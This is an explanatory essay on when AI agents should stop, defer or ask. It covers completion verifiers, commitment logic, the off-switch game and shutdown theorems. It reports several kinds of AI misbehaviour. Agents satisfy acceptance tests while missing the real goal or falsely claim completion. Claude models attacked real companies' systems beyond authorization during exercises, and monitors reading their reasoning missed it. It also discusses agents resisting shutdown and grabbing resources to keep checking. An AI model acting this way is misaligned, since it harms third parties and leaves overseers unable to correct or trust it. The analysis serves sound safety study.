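The program compares three documents. One is the contract, which someone other than the agent writes before the run. It defines a complete answer: which blanks the agent has to fill, which people, places and dates the evidence must cover, how many pieces of evidence each answer needs, and which calculations are allowed.

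Trusted software outside the agent compiles the ledger, which holds a receipt for every tool call. Each receipt records which tool the agent called, whether the call succeeded, where the value came from, and what it refers to. Each receipt also contains digests, which are short codes computed from the data. If anyone alters the data, its digest changes.

The certificate is the agent's claim. For each blank, it gives a value, the receipts that support the value, and the calculation that produced it. It also includes digests of the task description and the ledger, which tie the certificate to this task and this run.

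The verifier takes the certificate, the ledger and the contract as input and returns either "complete" or "continue". It returns "complete" only if every check passes, and "continue" if there is an internal error. The same three documents always produce the same result.

Suppose a company asks an agent how much revenue at its Leeds office rose from 2024 to 2025. The contract has one blank, the increase. It requires two receipts, for Leeds revenue in 2024 and in 2025, and allows one calculation, the later figure minus the earlier one. The agent has looked up three years: £310,000 for 2023, £340,000 for 2024 and £400,000 for 2025. By mistake it subtracts the 2023 figure and submits an increase of £90,000, citing the receipts for 2023 and 2025. The verifier makes its checks in this order:

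1. Does the certificate's digest of the task description match the trusted one? It does.
2. Do the task's identifier and the ledger's digest match? They do, so the certificate refers to this run's records.
3. Is any blank missing, is there a forbidden extra one, or do any identifiers conflict? The one blank is filled and nothing conflicts.
4. Do the cited receipts exist, and did the calls behind them succeed and pass validation? Both did.
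5. Are there the right number of receipts, for the right office, quantity and dates? There are two, and both give revenue for Leeds, but one is for 2023 and the contract requires 2024. The verifier returns "continue", with a code for a mismatch of scope.

The wrong answer would have passed the two remaining checks. The sixth tests whether the contract allows the calculation, and the contract allows subtraction. The seventh repeats the calculation, and £400,000 minus £310,000 is £90,000. Only the fifth check catches the wrong year. The agent can then cite the 2024 receipt, change the answer to £60,000, and pass all seven.

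If the company's database had labeled the 2023 figure as 2024, the verifier would have accepted the £90,000. Liu says explicitly that a certificate shows only that the recorded evidence supports the answer, under a contract and a ledger that the user has to trust, not that the answer is true.

### What the tests found

The first test used small invented databases and six kinds of question, such as finding the largest items or comparing two dates. Liu took 36 tasks with a correct, fully supported answer and made eight versions of each, each with a different fault, which gave 288 cases in which the agent should not stop. The faults included a missing answer, a receipt for the wrong entity, and a value altered after the agent had retrieved it. The evidence-carrying verifier allowed completion in none of these cases, while the comparison critic, taken from an existing agent program, allowed it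 in 252.

The critic was a weak baseline because it settled all of these cases with built-in shortcuts and never called a language model. It made 252 errors, exactly as many as a system that accepted every claim of "done". A language model that read the full record made only 56 errors, but it also rejected 18 of the 36 correct answers. That model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is from 2025, and a current one would probably do better. The faults also closely matched the rules that the verifier enforces, so the verifier's perfect score is little evidence that it would catch errors nobody anticipated.

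In the second, harder test, agents worked live on new tasks, starting either from finished work or from work with a gap they could still fix. The main analysis covers 66 runs from each starting point for every method. The "controller" is the program that normally surrounds the critic and gives a stuck agent one chance to recover.

| Method | Stopped too early, out of 66 unfinished starts | Wrongly continued, out of 66 finished starts | Supported completions, out of 132 |
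|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 47 | 0 | 84 |
| Critic with its controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The language model stopped too early less than half as often as the controller, but it wrongly continued in 21 of the 66 runs that were already finished, and it ended with the fewest supported completions. A more cautious checker can therefore leave the principal with less finished work, at least if the budget is tight. Each run here allowed only four decisions and three further tool calls.

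The evidence-carrying verifier did better on both counts, but in 35 of its 132 runs the agent still didn't reach a supported completion within the budget. The verifier led the controller in completed work by 97 to 92, a margin small enough that Liu claims only that the method is not much worse.

Compared with the controller, each run took 0.9 more decision turns on average, about 4,650 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds, and cost a quarter of a cent more. That is very little for a short database question. The study doesn't measure the cost for an overnight job, for which someone would also have to write a much longer contract.

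Liu also removed the checks one at a time to see which errors each prevented. The verifier accepted all 36 incomplete answers without the check for missing answers, and all 36 altered values without the repeat calculation. Without the scope check, it accepted 12 of the 36 cases with a wrong entity or date, and other checks caught the other 24. Removing the check for failed tool calls or the one for forged receipts made no difference because other checks caught those errors, though Liu warns that this doesn't make the two checks unnecessary. The test included no forbidden calculations, so the value of the check for them is unknown.

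### The condition and its purpose

All of these checkers compare the work with a standard that somebody wrote or that the checker inferred from the instructions. The main objection is that they only move the authority to decide when a task is over from the agent to whoever wrote the condition. Even a perfectly reliable checker will accept work that meets the condition but misses its purpose, as in the overnight migration.

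It is easy to write a condition that allows this. Anthropic's guide to loops gives the example of raising a home page's score on Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages, to at least 90. An agent could probably do that by removing the pictures. In a forum post, *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user describes tests that passed even though the request they were meant to check had failed. The user suspected that Codex relied too heavily on tests it had written to fit its own assumptions. This is one person's account, but the problem is common on benchmarks too. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) points out that none of the harnesses it studied shows the agent the real acceptance criterion, so the agent has to invent its own and produce the evidence that it has been met. In three failed runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy, attributed it to something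 outside its work, such as a fault in its own test program, and stopped.

Sometimes the agent also writes the condition for finishing. Trail of Bits recommends letting Codex draft the goal, because it can describe the code and its own habits better than the engineers can. Before the run starts, the engineers ask Codex to find and close loopholes that would let a model satisfy the draft without doing the work properly. This probably produces better conditions than most people would write on their own. But it gives some of the authority back to the model, and a model that misses a shortcut when it writes the condition may also fail to recognize it as a shortcut when it does the work.

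The usual reply is to write better conditions. Anthropic suggests adding constraints on what must not change along the way, such as the other test files. OpenAI's examples include a migration in which every screen must look exactly the same afterwards. Constraints like these rule out the shortcuts the writer has thought of. The owner of the migration could have required the whole project to compile cleanly, but only if they had realized in advance that the tests might not cover everything.

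Adding requirements can also backfire. Trail of Bits found that Codex kept returning to the same part of zlib, a widely used compression library, so the engineers added a demand for broad coverage. Codex then worked on coverage and got worse at finding bugs. Results improved when the engineers gave five sessions one promising area each and let a sixth search anywhere. A constraint that the agent either respects or breaks seems safer than a second goal that competes with the first for effort.

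The level of detail in the request also matters. When the engineers asked only for bugs in a project, Codex kept running and reported trivial ones, because it had no way to tell when it was done. When they gave it the exact cause of a known bug and asked for similar ones, it found none. When they described the type of bug in one sentence, it found many, nine of which they reported. They also learned to treat "no bugs found" as an intermediate result, since Codex sometimes gave up too soon on heavily audited code.

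The other reply is to have a person approve the result. In the firm's search for bugs in the Rust compiler, two different models had to agree that each candidate was a genuine security problem, and a person then checked it before submission. Brownell told VentureBeat that a human decision matters far more for tasks that need design judgment. The disadvantage is that the person has to be available and has to check properly. In an OpenAI example that limits this burden, an agent improves a set of prompts until they reach a target score, but stops and lets a person take over if further changes would need guidance on product or policy.

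### Which checker suits which task

The working model's own judgment is usually enough for short or exploratory jobs, because the user reads each answer and can ask for more. Anthropic recommends its ordinary loop for these jobs, and /goal for jobs where the user already knows what counts as done.

A judge that only reads the conversation suits long jobs with a result that one command can show, such as a full compile or an empty queue of bug reports. It is a poor choice when the agent has to review a folder of documents, because the main risk is that the agent skips some of them, and no command would show that. A program that records which documents the agent opened would be more useful there.

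Evidence-carrying termination suits tasks where someone can list the required answers in advance, such as the figures in a financial report, and calculate each one from records. It can't check whether an essay is persuasive, because none of its permitted calculations measures persuasiveness.

When tests cover only part of a program's behavior, the evidence favors a critic that can run the program. Such a critic may also help with work that people judge by eye. Zhang and colleagues had human raters compare games, data displays and other visual products made with and without checks. Products made with a critic won 13 to 24 percentage points more of the comparisons than they lost. The margin was about 3 points for the one self-checking design they tested at completion. However, the raters worked from a written brief and were not the people who wanted the product.

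## When should an agent give up a goal?

Claude Code's judge has no verdict for work that is no longer needed. Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models existed, when they tried to specify how firmly a software agent should hold on to its goals. An agent gets nothing done if it constantly reconsiders its goals, but if it never does, it keeps working on jobs that are pointless or impossible. The standard theory, from *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990), defines commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal.

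### Persistent and relativized goals

The basic notion in the theory is the persistent goal. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, gives a definition in symbols. For a state of affairs p, and with the symbol for the agent left out, it comes to this:

P-GOAL(p) ≡ BEL(¬p) ∧ GOAL(LATER p) ∧ [(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p)) BEFORE ¬GOAL(LATER p)]

BEL means that the agent believes something, and GOAL means that it has something as a goal. LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some point. The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". □ means "always", so □¬p means that p will never be true. "a BEFORE b" means that if b ever happens, a happens first.

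The agent has the goal that p come true, believes that p isn't true yet, and won't drop the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be.

Agents usually take on a goal for a reason, and the reason can disappear. The relativized version adds the reason, q, to the list of ways out:

P-R-GOAL(p, q) ≡ BEL(¬p) ∧ GOAL(LATER p) ∧ [(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p) ∨ BEL(¬q)) BEFORE ¬GOAL(LATER p)]

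The agent may now also drop the goal once it believes q is false. Lecture slides by Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, list the same three conditions for dropping a team's shared goal, except that the members must hold the beliefs mutually.

The new exit condition is weaker than the other two because it allows the agent to drop the goal but doesn't force it to. In this theory, an agent can't have a goal that contradicts its beliefs. LATER p requires p to be false now and true at some later point, so an agent that comes to believe that p is already true, or that it never will be, loses the goal automatically. An agent that comes to believe that q is false, however, can keep the goal and still fit the definition. A designer who wants an agent to stop when its reason is gone has to add a separate rule.

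In the overnight migration, let p be "the whole code base works with the new library" and q be "the owner wants the migration". At 3 a.m. the tests pass. If the agent takes this as proof of p, it can stop, even though two modules may be broken, because the definition depends only on what the agent believes. It could also stop if it concluded that the new library couldn't support the billing function, because it would then believe p impossible. The vending-machine agent that declared its business dead stopped for this reason, but its belief was false. The owner's e-mail makes q false, so the agent can stop as soon as it reads the message, whether or not the modules compile.

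An agent that has only a completion condition can stop only when it judges the job done. Codex's "blocked" and Claude Code's "impossible" also let an agent stop when it judges that it can't finish the job, but neither covers the case where the reason for the goal no longer holds.

How much the missing exit would help depends on the choice of q. Suppose the owner ordered the migration because the old library was about to lose its security updates, and the library's makers then extend support by two years. If q is the owner's wish, the agent continues. If q is the loss of updates, the agent may stop, even though the owner may still want the migration for other reasons. The owner's wish is the safer choice because it leaves the decision with the owner, and an agent that notices the extension can still ask whether to continue. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* uses a similar rule,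 in which agents keep a requested goal until the requester cancels it. Its agents can also resume a goal they wrongly judged impossible, which would have helped the vending machine agent.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goal, whereas Cohen and Levesque had defined it in terms of the other two. Rao and Georgeff can therefore describe different degrees of commitment by changing only the rule for how long an intention lasts. In the table, φ is what the agent intends, ◇ means "eventually", and "optional" means true in at least one possible future.

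| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes that it has succeeded | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | it believes that it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) |
| Open-minded | it believes that it has succeeded, or no longer has success as a goal | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) |

If the new library can't support the billing function, a blindly committed agent keeps trying, while a single-minded one gives up once it realizes this. After the owner's e-mail, only the open-minded agent can stop. The single-minded agent carries on because the migration is still possible.

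Rao and Georgeff match their single-minded agent, if its beliefs are true, with Cohen and Levesque's agent that has a persistent goal, and their open-minded agent with the one whose persistent goal is relativized. But the conditions for giving up differ in a way that matters for long tasks. Cohen and Levesque's agent has to believe that the goal is impossible before giving up, while a single-minded agent can stop as soon as it no longer believes that the goal is possible. After 30 failed attempts to replace the billing function, an agent may have no reason left to think the job can be done, but no proof that it can't. It would have to keep working under a persistent goal but could stop under the single-minded rule, at some risk of giving up on a job that was merely difficult.

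An agent that could drop a job whenever its own goals changed would be of little use to a principal. Open-mindedness makes sense for delegated work only if the agent's goals are tied to what the principal wants. Rao and Georgeff leave how an agent should revise its goals to other work, but they do suggest a mixed strategy that would suit many jobs, in which the agent is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such an agent would drop the migration if the owner cancelled it, but wouldn't rethink how it converts modules every time one caused problems.

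The theory also suggests a risk in limiting how an agent can give up an intention. Rao and Georgeff assume that every agent eventually gives up each of its intentions. A blindly committed agent can give one up only by believing that it has succeeded, so it will inevitably come to believe this (their first theorem). The belief is guaranteed to be true only under the further assumption that the agent's beliefs are always correct.

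Creel recounts a similar oddity that Munindar Singh found in Cohen and Levesque's theory. Suppose an agent's goal is that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, stand on top of Mount Everest. The theory assumes that no agent keeps a goal forever, so the agent must eventually drop this one. If it never comes to believe that the ascent is impossible, it can drop the goal only by believing that Kohl is on the summit. If it is also never wrong about such things, the theory implies that Kohl reaches the summit, even if nobody does anything to get him there. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in a paper with the same title as the thesis, fix this by requiring a committed agent to form a plan at some point and act on it, unless it first comes to believe that the goal is impossible.

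These results are about logic and aren't evidence about language models. Still, a harness that accepts only "done" as an ending puts a real agent in roughly the same position as the blindly committed one, because the agent can end an impossible task only by falsely claiming to have completed it. OpenAI reduced o3's false claims by rewarding it for admitting failure, which is consistent with this explanation.

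### How often should an agent reconsider?

All these reasons for giving up a goal depend on the agent's beliefs, and an agent can't learn that its goal has become pointless unless it checks. Checking takes time that the agent could spend on the task. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, measured this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear, stay open for a while and vanish. The agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes. It chooses a hole, plans a route and starts moving, but holes continue to appear and vanish while it plans.

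The researchers varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before it reconsidered. "Bold" agents finished the whole plan before reconsidering, while "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step. They measured success as the share of available points the agent scored during the run.

Bold agents did better in a slowly changing world, because cautious ones spent much of their time confirming plans that were still good. All agents did worse as the world changed faster, but the bold ones' performance fell further, since they kept walking toward holes that had closed and passed up new ones nearby. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, provided that planning took little enough time. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that stayed committed to their plans but noticed if the target hole disappeared. These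 did better than the purely bold agents, which suggests that what an agent watches for can matter as much as how often it reconsiders its plan.

Tileworld is a toy environment, and its agents had to run a full round of planning each time they reconsidered. An agent doing office work can often check whether the reason for its task still holds much faster than it can rethink its method. If the overnight agent checked for a message from the owner once an hour, and the owner was equally likely to cancel at any moment, it would waste half an hour of work on average after a cancellation. Checking every five minutes would cut that to two and a half minutes, and each check would take only a few seconds. Reconsidering the whole approach to the migration that often would take too much time.

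### The agent that always checks once more

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that some agents would never stop pursuing even a modest goal. His example is an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. If the AI chooses whatever action gives the highest probability that it has met the goal, it will keep counting the paperclips after it has made them, because it can never be completely sure that its count and its memory are correct. Counting again raises the probability slightly, while stopping doesn't raise it at all. Bostrom worries less about the wasted time than about the resources that a very capable system could take over to reduce its remaining uncertainty.

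Suppose the overnight agent has fixed every fault it knows of and estimates a 5% chance that one remains. A thorough check finds a remaining fault 90% of the time, and the agent can then fix it at no extra cost. If the check finds nothing, its estimate falls to (0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95), or about 0.5%. Each further clean check divides the estimate by roughly ten. The last column of the table multiplies the chance that the next check finds a fault by £10,000, the assumed value of a working migration.

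| Clean checks so far | Chance that a fault remains | Expected value of one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | £450 |
| 1 | 0.52% | £47 |
| 2 | 0.053% | £4.73 |
| 3 | 0.0053% | £0.47 |
| 4 | 0.00053% | £0.05 |

An agent can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. If it maximizes only the probability of success, it always has a reason to check again, because its goal includes no penalty for extra checks.

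A test that misses a fault once will often miss it again, so an agent soon learns nothing more by repeating it. The figures above assume instead that each check has an independent chance of finding the fault. When repetition stops helping, a maximizing agent has a reason to look for new kinds of check, using more computers or wider access, which is closer to what Bostrom feared.

Today's coding agents don't behave like this. Zheng and colleagues found that on research-engineering tasks, agents often stop while there are still points to gain. The argument applies to an agent that maximizes a probability, and it's unclear how close a trained language model will ever come to that. The argument applies more directly to harnesses that send the agent back to work until some measure of confidence can't rise any further.

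One reply is to set a confidence threshold at which the agent stops. With a threshold of 99.9%, the agent in the table would stop after two clean checks. But this fails when no available check can raise the agent's confidence to the threshold. Suppose one of the five percentage points of doubt comes from faults that no test can find tonight, perhaps in code that runs only at the end of the tax year. The agent's confidence would then level off just below 99%, however many clean checks it made, and it would never stop. It would stop with a threshold of 98%, but to choose that number correctly, the owner would have to know in advance how much doubt would remain.

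A threshold also doesn't restrict how the agent reaches the goal. Bostrom pointed out that an extreme plan can meet a 95% threshold just as a modest one does, so an agent that accepts any plan that meets it might still pick the extreme one. And because the agent estimates the probability itself, a threshold doesn't protect against a model that assigns 99.9% probability to something false.

Putting a price on effort lets an agent decide when to stop without relying on a fixed level of confidence. If each check costs £20, the first two are worth making because they bring in £450 and £47, but the third isn't. CaRT similarly applies a small penalty for each further question to a patient. The method tolerates large errors about the stakes. If a working migration were worth £10 million, a thousand times the value assumed here, the agent would make five checks instead of two.

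Charging an agent for the resources it uses fails when some costs are left out. If the agent pays for its own computing time but not for the load its tests put on the company's live database, it will keep testing against the live database. If it can start sub-agents without being charged for their time, it has no reason to limit their use. Too high a price has the opposite effect. If each check costs £500, the agent will make none and hand over work that has a one-in-twenty chance of being broken.

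The most direct reply is to put limits into the goal, so that the agent aims to do as much of the migration as it can by 6 a.m. with £50 of computing. Bostrom's agent would then gain nothing from the five-hundredth check if it fell after six. The limits need to be in the goal itself, because an agent whose goal is simply to finish the migration has something to gain from avoiding a harness's six o'clock cut-off.

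An agent that maximizes within limits will use all the time and resources it is allowed. If its deadline is 6:00 a.m., it might finish by midnight and check its work until 5:59. The deadline can also fall halfway through converting the live database, so the goal would need to include a safe state to stop in. Limiting an agent's effects is harder than limiting its effort. Before six, the agent could schedule a test program to run every night from then on, so the work would continue after the deadline even though the agent had kept to its limits.

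A penalty for each check and a time limit would deal with most ordinary overruns, but neither would have made the agent stop at 3 a.m. in response to the owner's e-mail. All the replies are based on the assumption that the goal is still worth something, and they differ only on how much more effort it deserves.

### When the reason disappears and the agent carries on

An agent can have good evidence that its reason for pursuing a goal no longer holds and still keep pursuing it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described fictional targets and an environment without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The exercise justified the attacks only as long as everything the models touched was simulated.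 That condition, which corresponds to q in a relativized goal, was false.

Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence during its run that the systems were real. Anthropic later showed the results the model had received to fresh copies of it, one at a time and without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized such evidence as real only three times. It usually described what it saw as part of a simulation, and sometimes took signs that the systems were real as proof of how elaborate the simulation was.

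As the run went on, the model also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic tested this by interrupting copies of the run at many points and asking the model about it. Shortly after the model committed to its most harmful plan, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. Roughly 200 actions later the figure was about 15%, and for long stretches after that it was close to zero.

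A further experiment suggests that the model's failure to conclude that q was false doesn't fully explain why it continued. Anthropic went back to the point where the model was about to commit to the plan and edited the preceding output to make the surroundings look more clearly real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the edit. It abandoned that route every time only when a line stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. The model's goal did depend on q, but it took near certainty that q was false to make the model stop reliably. An agent about to damage someone else's property should stop on much weaker evidence.

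The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet it had reached was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realized its mistake and stopped at once, but in most of Anthropic's replays it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was within the scope of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, so it had mainly misjudged what it was authorized to do.

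Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but it has since withdrawn that explanation as too confident. It now describes the models' reasoning as biased toward continuing, but it hasn't found a single cause in training, and its methods can't determine what a model really believed. METR is investigating the incidents independently. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

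A judge that reads the agent's own account might not have helped. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happen did catch this kind of behavior.

A fresh reminder often stopped the model. Anthropic inserted a message close to the harmful actions, restating which systems the task covered. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing in the conversation. It did so in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the message, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. If ordinary jobs show a similar pattern, an instruction such as "stop if I cancel" given at the start of an overnight run may have little effect hours later, and the harness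 would do better to repeat it during the run.

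## When should an agent ask instead of deciding for itself?

An agent that can't tell whether its task is finished can also defer to its principal, either by asking or by pausing until an answer comes. A question interrupts the principal and delays the work, so asking only makes sense when guessing is likely to cause more trouble.

### A rule for asking

Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the task being done. Let S be the loss from stopping too early, R the loss from continuing after the task is done, and c the loss from asking. Assume for now that the principal always gives the right answer. The expected loss is (1 − p)S for stopping, pR for continuing and c for asking, and the agent should choose the option with the smallest.

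In the overnight migration, suppose S is 10, because stopping too early would put broken modules in the next release, and R is 40, because an agent that keeps editing finished code may break it. The penalty for asking is 2. Stopping is better than asking when (1 − p) × 10 is less than 2, which means p is above 0.8. Continuing is better than asking when 40p is less than 2, which means p is below 0.05. The agent should ask when p is between 0.05 and 0.8.

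A premature stop does less harm if the harness can resume the run. If S is 3 instead of 10, the agent should ask only between 0.05 and about 0.33, and stop above that.

| Chance that the task is done | Loss from stopping, S = 10 | Loss from stopping, S = 3 | Loss from continuing | Loss from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.8 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 2.4 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1.2 | 24 | 2 |
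| 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 36 | 2 |

The lower figure for S applies only if the agent reports that the task may be unfinished, so that somebody knows to resume the run.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p, but agents tend to be too confident that they have finished. In the robot tasks described earlier, more than a quarter of Claude Opus 5's claims of success were wrong. If S is 10, stopping on such a claim loses about 2.7 on average, so the agent should ask. But if it estimates that its claims are 95% reliable, it calculates an expected loss of only 0.5 and stops. GPT-6 Astra's claims were right 95% of the time on the same tasks, so it could stop without asking. A harness could therefore make better decisions by using the agent's record on similar jobs instead of the agent's own estimate.

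If p is inflated, the agent can also ask needless questions early in a job, when it should keep working, but each of those questions does no harm beyond the interruption.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study whether a machine whose only goal is to serve its principal's interests has a reason to ask. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it act or switch it off. The human knows U and chooses rationally, and the robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human.

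A robot that decides alone will act if the average value of U is positive, so it can expect max(E[U], 0). If it waits, the human allows the action only when U is positive, so it can expect E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from waiting is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and it thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking without asking is worth 40. Alice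 would then approve 90% of the time, and the bookings she approves would be worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. An assistant that is more confident Alice will approve still gains by asking, but only by 0.5.

The stopping rule is a version of this game with two possible outcomes. The action is to continue the task, so U is S if the task is unfinished and −R if it is finished. Δ then equals the smaller of (1 − p)S and pR, which is the loss the agent would expect if it made the best choice on its own. If that loss is greater than c, the agent should ask.

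In the original game, asking doesn't reduce the payoff. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that the main result depends on this assumption. If asking reduces the payoff by even 1, the confident assistant should book the hotel without asking.

### Humans who give the wrong answer

Neth's main objection is that people make mistakes. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, however much is at stake. In the second hotel example, asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, and very few people are that reliable. In the first example, where the assistant is much less sure, asking is still better until Alice is wrong about 31% of the time.

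People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by having the human err mostly when the choice hardly matters, which gives the machine less reason to avoid asking. They also agree that a machine shouldn't always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child turn it off.

Neth accepts that an assistant may be right to ignore a human who is likely to be wrong, if the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable. But designers would then have to give it reasonable beliefs about what people want, which is probably as hard as specifying the right goal. The game was meant to avoid that difficulty.

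Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. An assistant that may ignore Alice's answer can't expect to do worse by hearing it, provided that listening takes no time or resources and the assistant reasons well. With an error rate of 2%, the confident assistant would hear her say no and book the hotel anyway. Similarly, an agent that asks whether the migration is finished and then decides for itself has consulted the owner but kept the termination authority.

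### Machines that are wrongly certain

The robot in the game is uncertain about what the human wants, but it considers the correct range of possibilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when that range is wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general approach behind the game, in which a machine learns what a person wants from what the person does.

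In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the robot's reward function, and a separate 50% chance that a certain action is harmful. In the 5% of cases where both are true, the robot takes the action and the human loses 50 points. Telling the robot to shut down doesn't help, because it treats the instruction as evidence about the human's preferences, and the faulty function makes the action look good whatever those preferences are. The human can never gain more than 2 points, so they lose points on average whatever they do.

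If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, the human's expected gain is 0.9. But a faulty robot will take any route it can find on which the instruction never reaches it. Carey concludes that designers need a small, simple shutdown module that they can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The nearest equivalent for a coding agent is a stop button in the harness that ends the process without any input from the model.

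Any method can fail if somebody implements it wrongly, as a comment under the forum post *cirl corrigibility is fragile* points out, but some methods need much more to go right than others. A shutdown module can be a few lines of code, while the off-switch game needs the robot's whole picture of human preferences to be roughly correct. *Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions that would guarantee that a machine of this type shuts down when it should. One is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and another is that the machine knows everything the human has observed. An agent that can't see why its owner cancelled a project doesn't meet the second condition.

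### Machines that have learned enough

Asking also becomes less valuable as the machine learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that a machine could avoid being switched off, study people until it had learned all it could about their preferences, and then act on its own conclusions. In the formula, Δ falls to zero once all the values of U that the machine still considers possible are on the same side of zero. A machine that foresees this may already have a reason to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their model doesn't cover this case, since the machine's only source of information in it is the human's decision about the switch.

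A machine that has learned the right preferences does no harm by not asking. Arbital accepts this but is concerned with machines that learn the wrong ones and then see no reason to listen. This objection matters less for ordinary delegated work, because owners change their minds. What the overnight agent had learned about its owner's wishes by midnight was out of date by 3 a.m., and only the owner could correct it.

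### Agents that would rather not be stopped

An agent whose goals favor continuing has a reason not to ask, since it might be told to stop. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. The theorems assume that the agent's preferences are consistent in several ways.

The first theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't mind the act of interfering with the button. If the agent prefers that the button stay unpressed, it will try to stop anyone from pressing it, and if it prefers to be shut down, it will try to get someone to press the button.

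The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover 0 to 5 in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 of those pairs.

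The third theorem is about patience. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts in the next step than 50 in this one would also give up 50 facts now to avoid being shut down before the next step. More patient agents are more useful, but they will also give up more to control the shutdown button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the theorems describe agents that nobody has asked to stop. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk may still drop it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that continuing could do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying the request and evading it, contrary to the first theorem's assumption.

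Thornley doubts that training can reliably make an agent averse to interfering with the shutdown button. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still hide its behavior or talk people out of pressing it, and nobody can yet measure how strong such an aversion is. Thorstad replies that this matters only if the agent is otherwise willing to ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe, which assumes much more than that the agent sometimes fails to do what people want.

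This reply is persuasive about catastrophes, which are Thorstad's subject, but less reassuring about ordinary jobs, where even a mild bias toward continuing could stop an agent from asking whether the owner still wants the work.

One proposed remedy is to train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful, because they ignore what they could gain by running longer. Such training would also be odd for an agent that has to judge when a task is finished, since the ideal agent would be equally likely to end up with a run of any available length.

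### Do agents ask when they should?

Current language models differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on tasks from a simulated company that lacked some necessary information, and gave them a tool for asking the user. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came, on average, a little before halfway through the run, and Sonnet's at about halfway. By then an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

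All three models are about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. The figures don't show how often the models should have asked. A model that never asks is surely asking too little when every task has something missing, but an agent can sometimes work out the missing detail or do without it.

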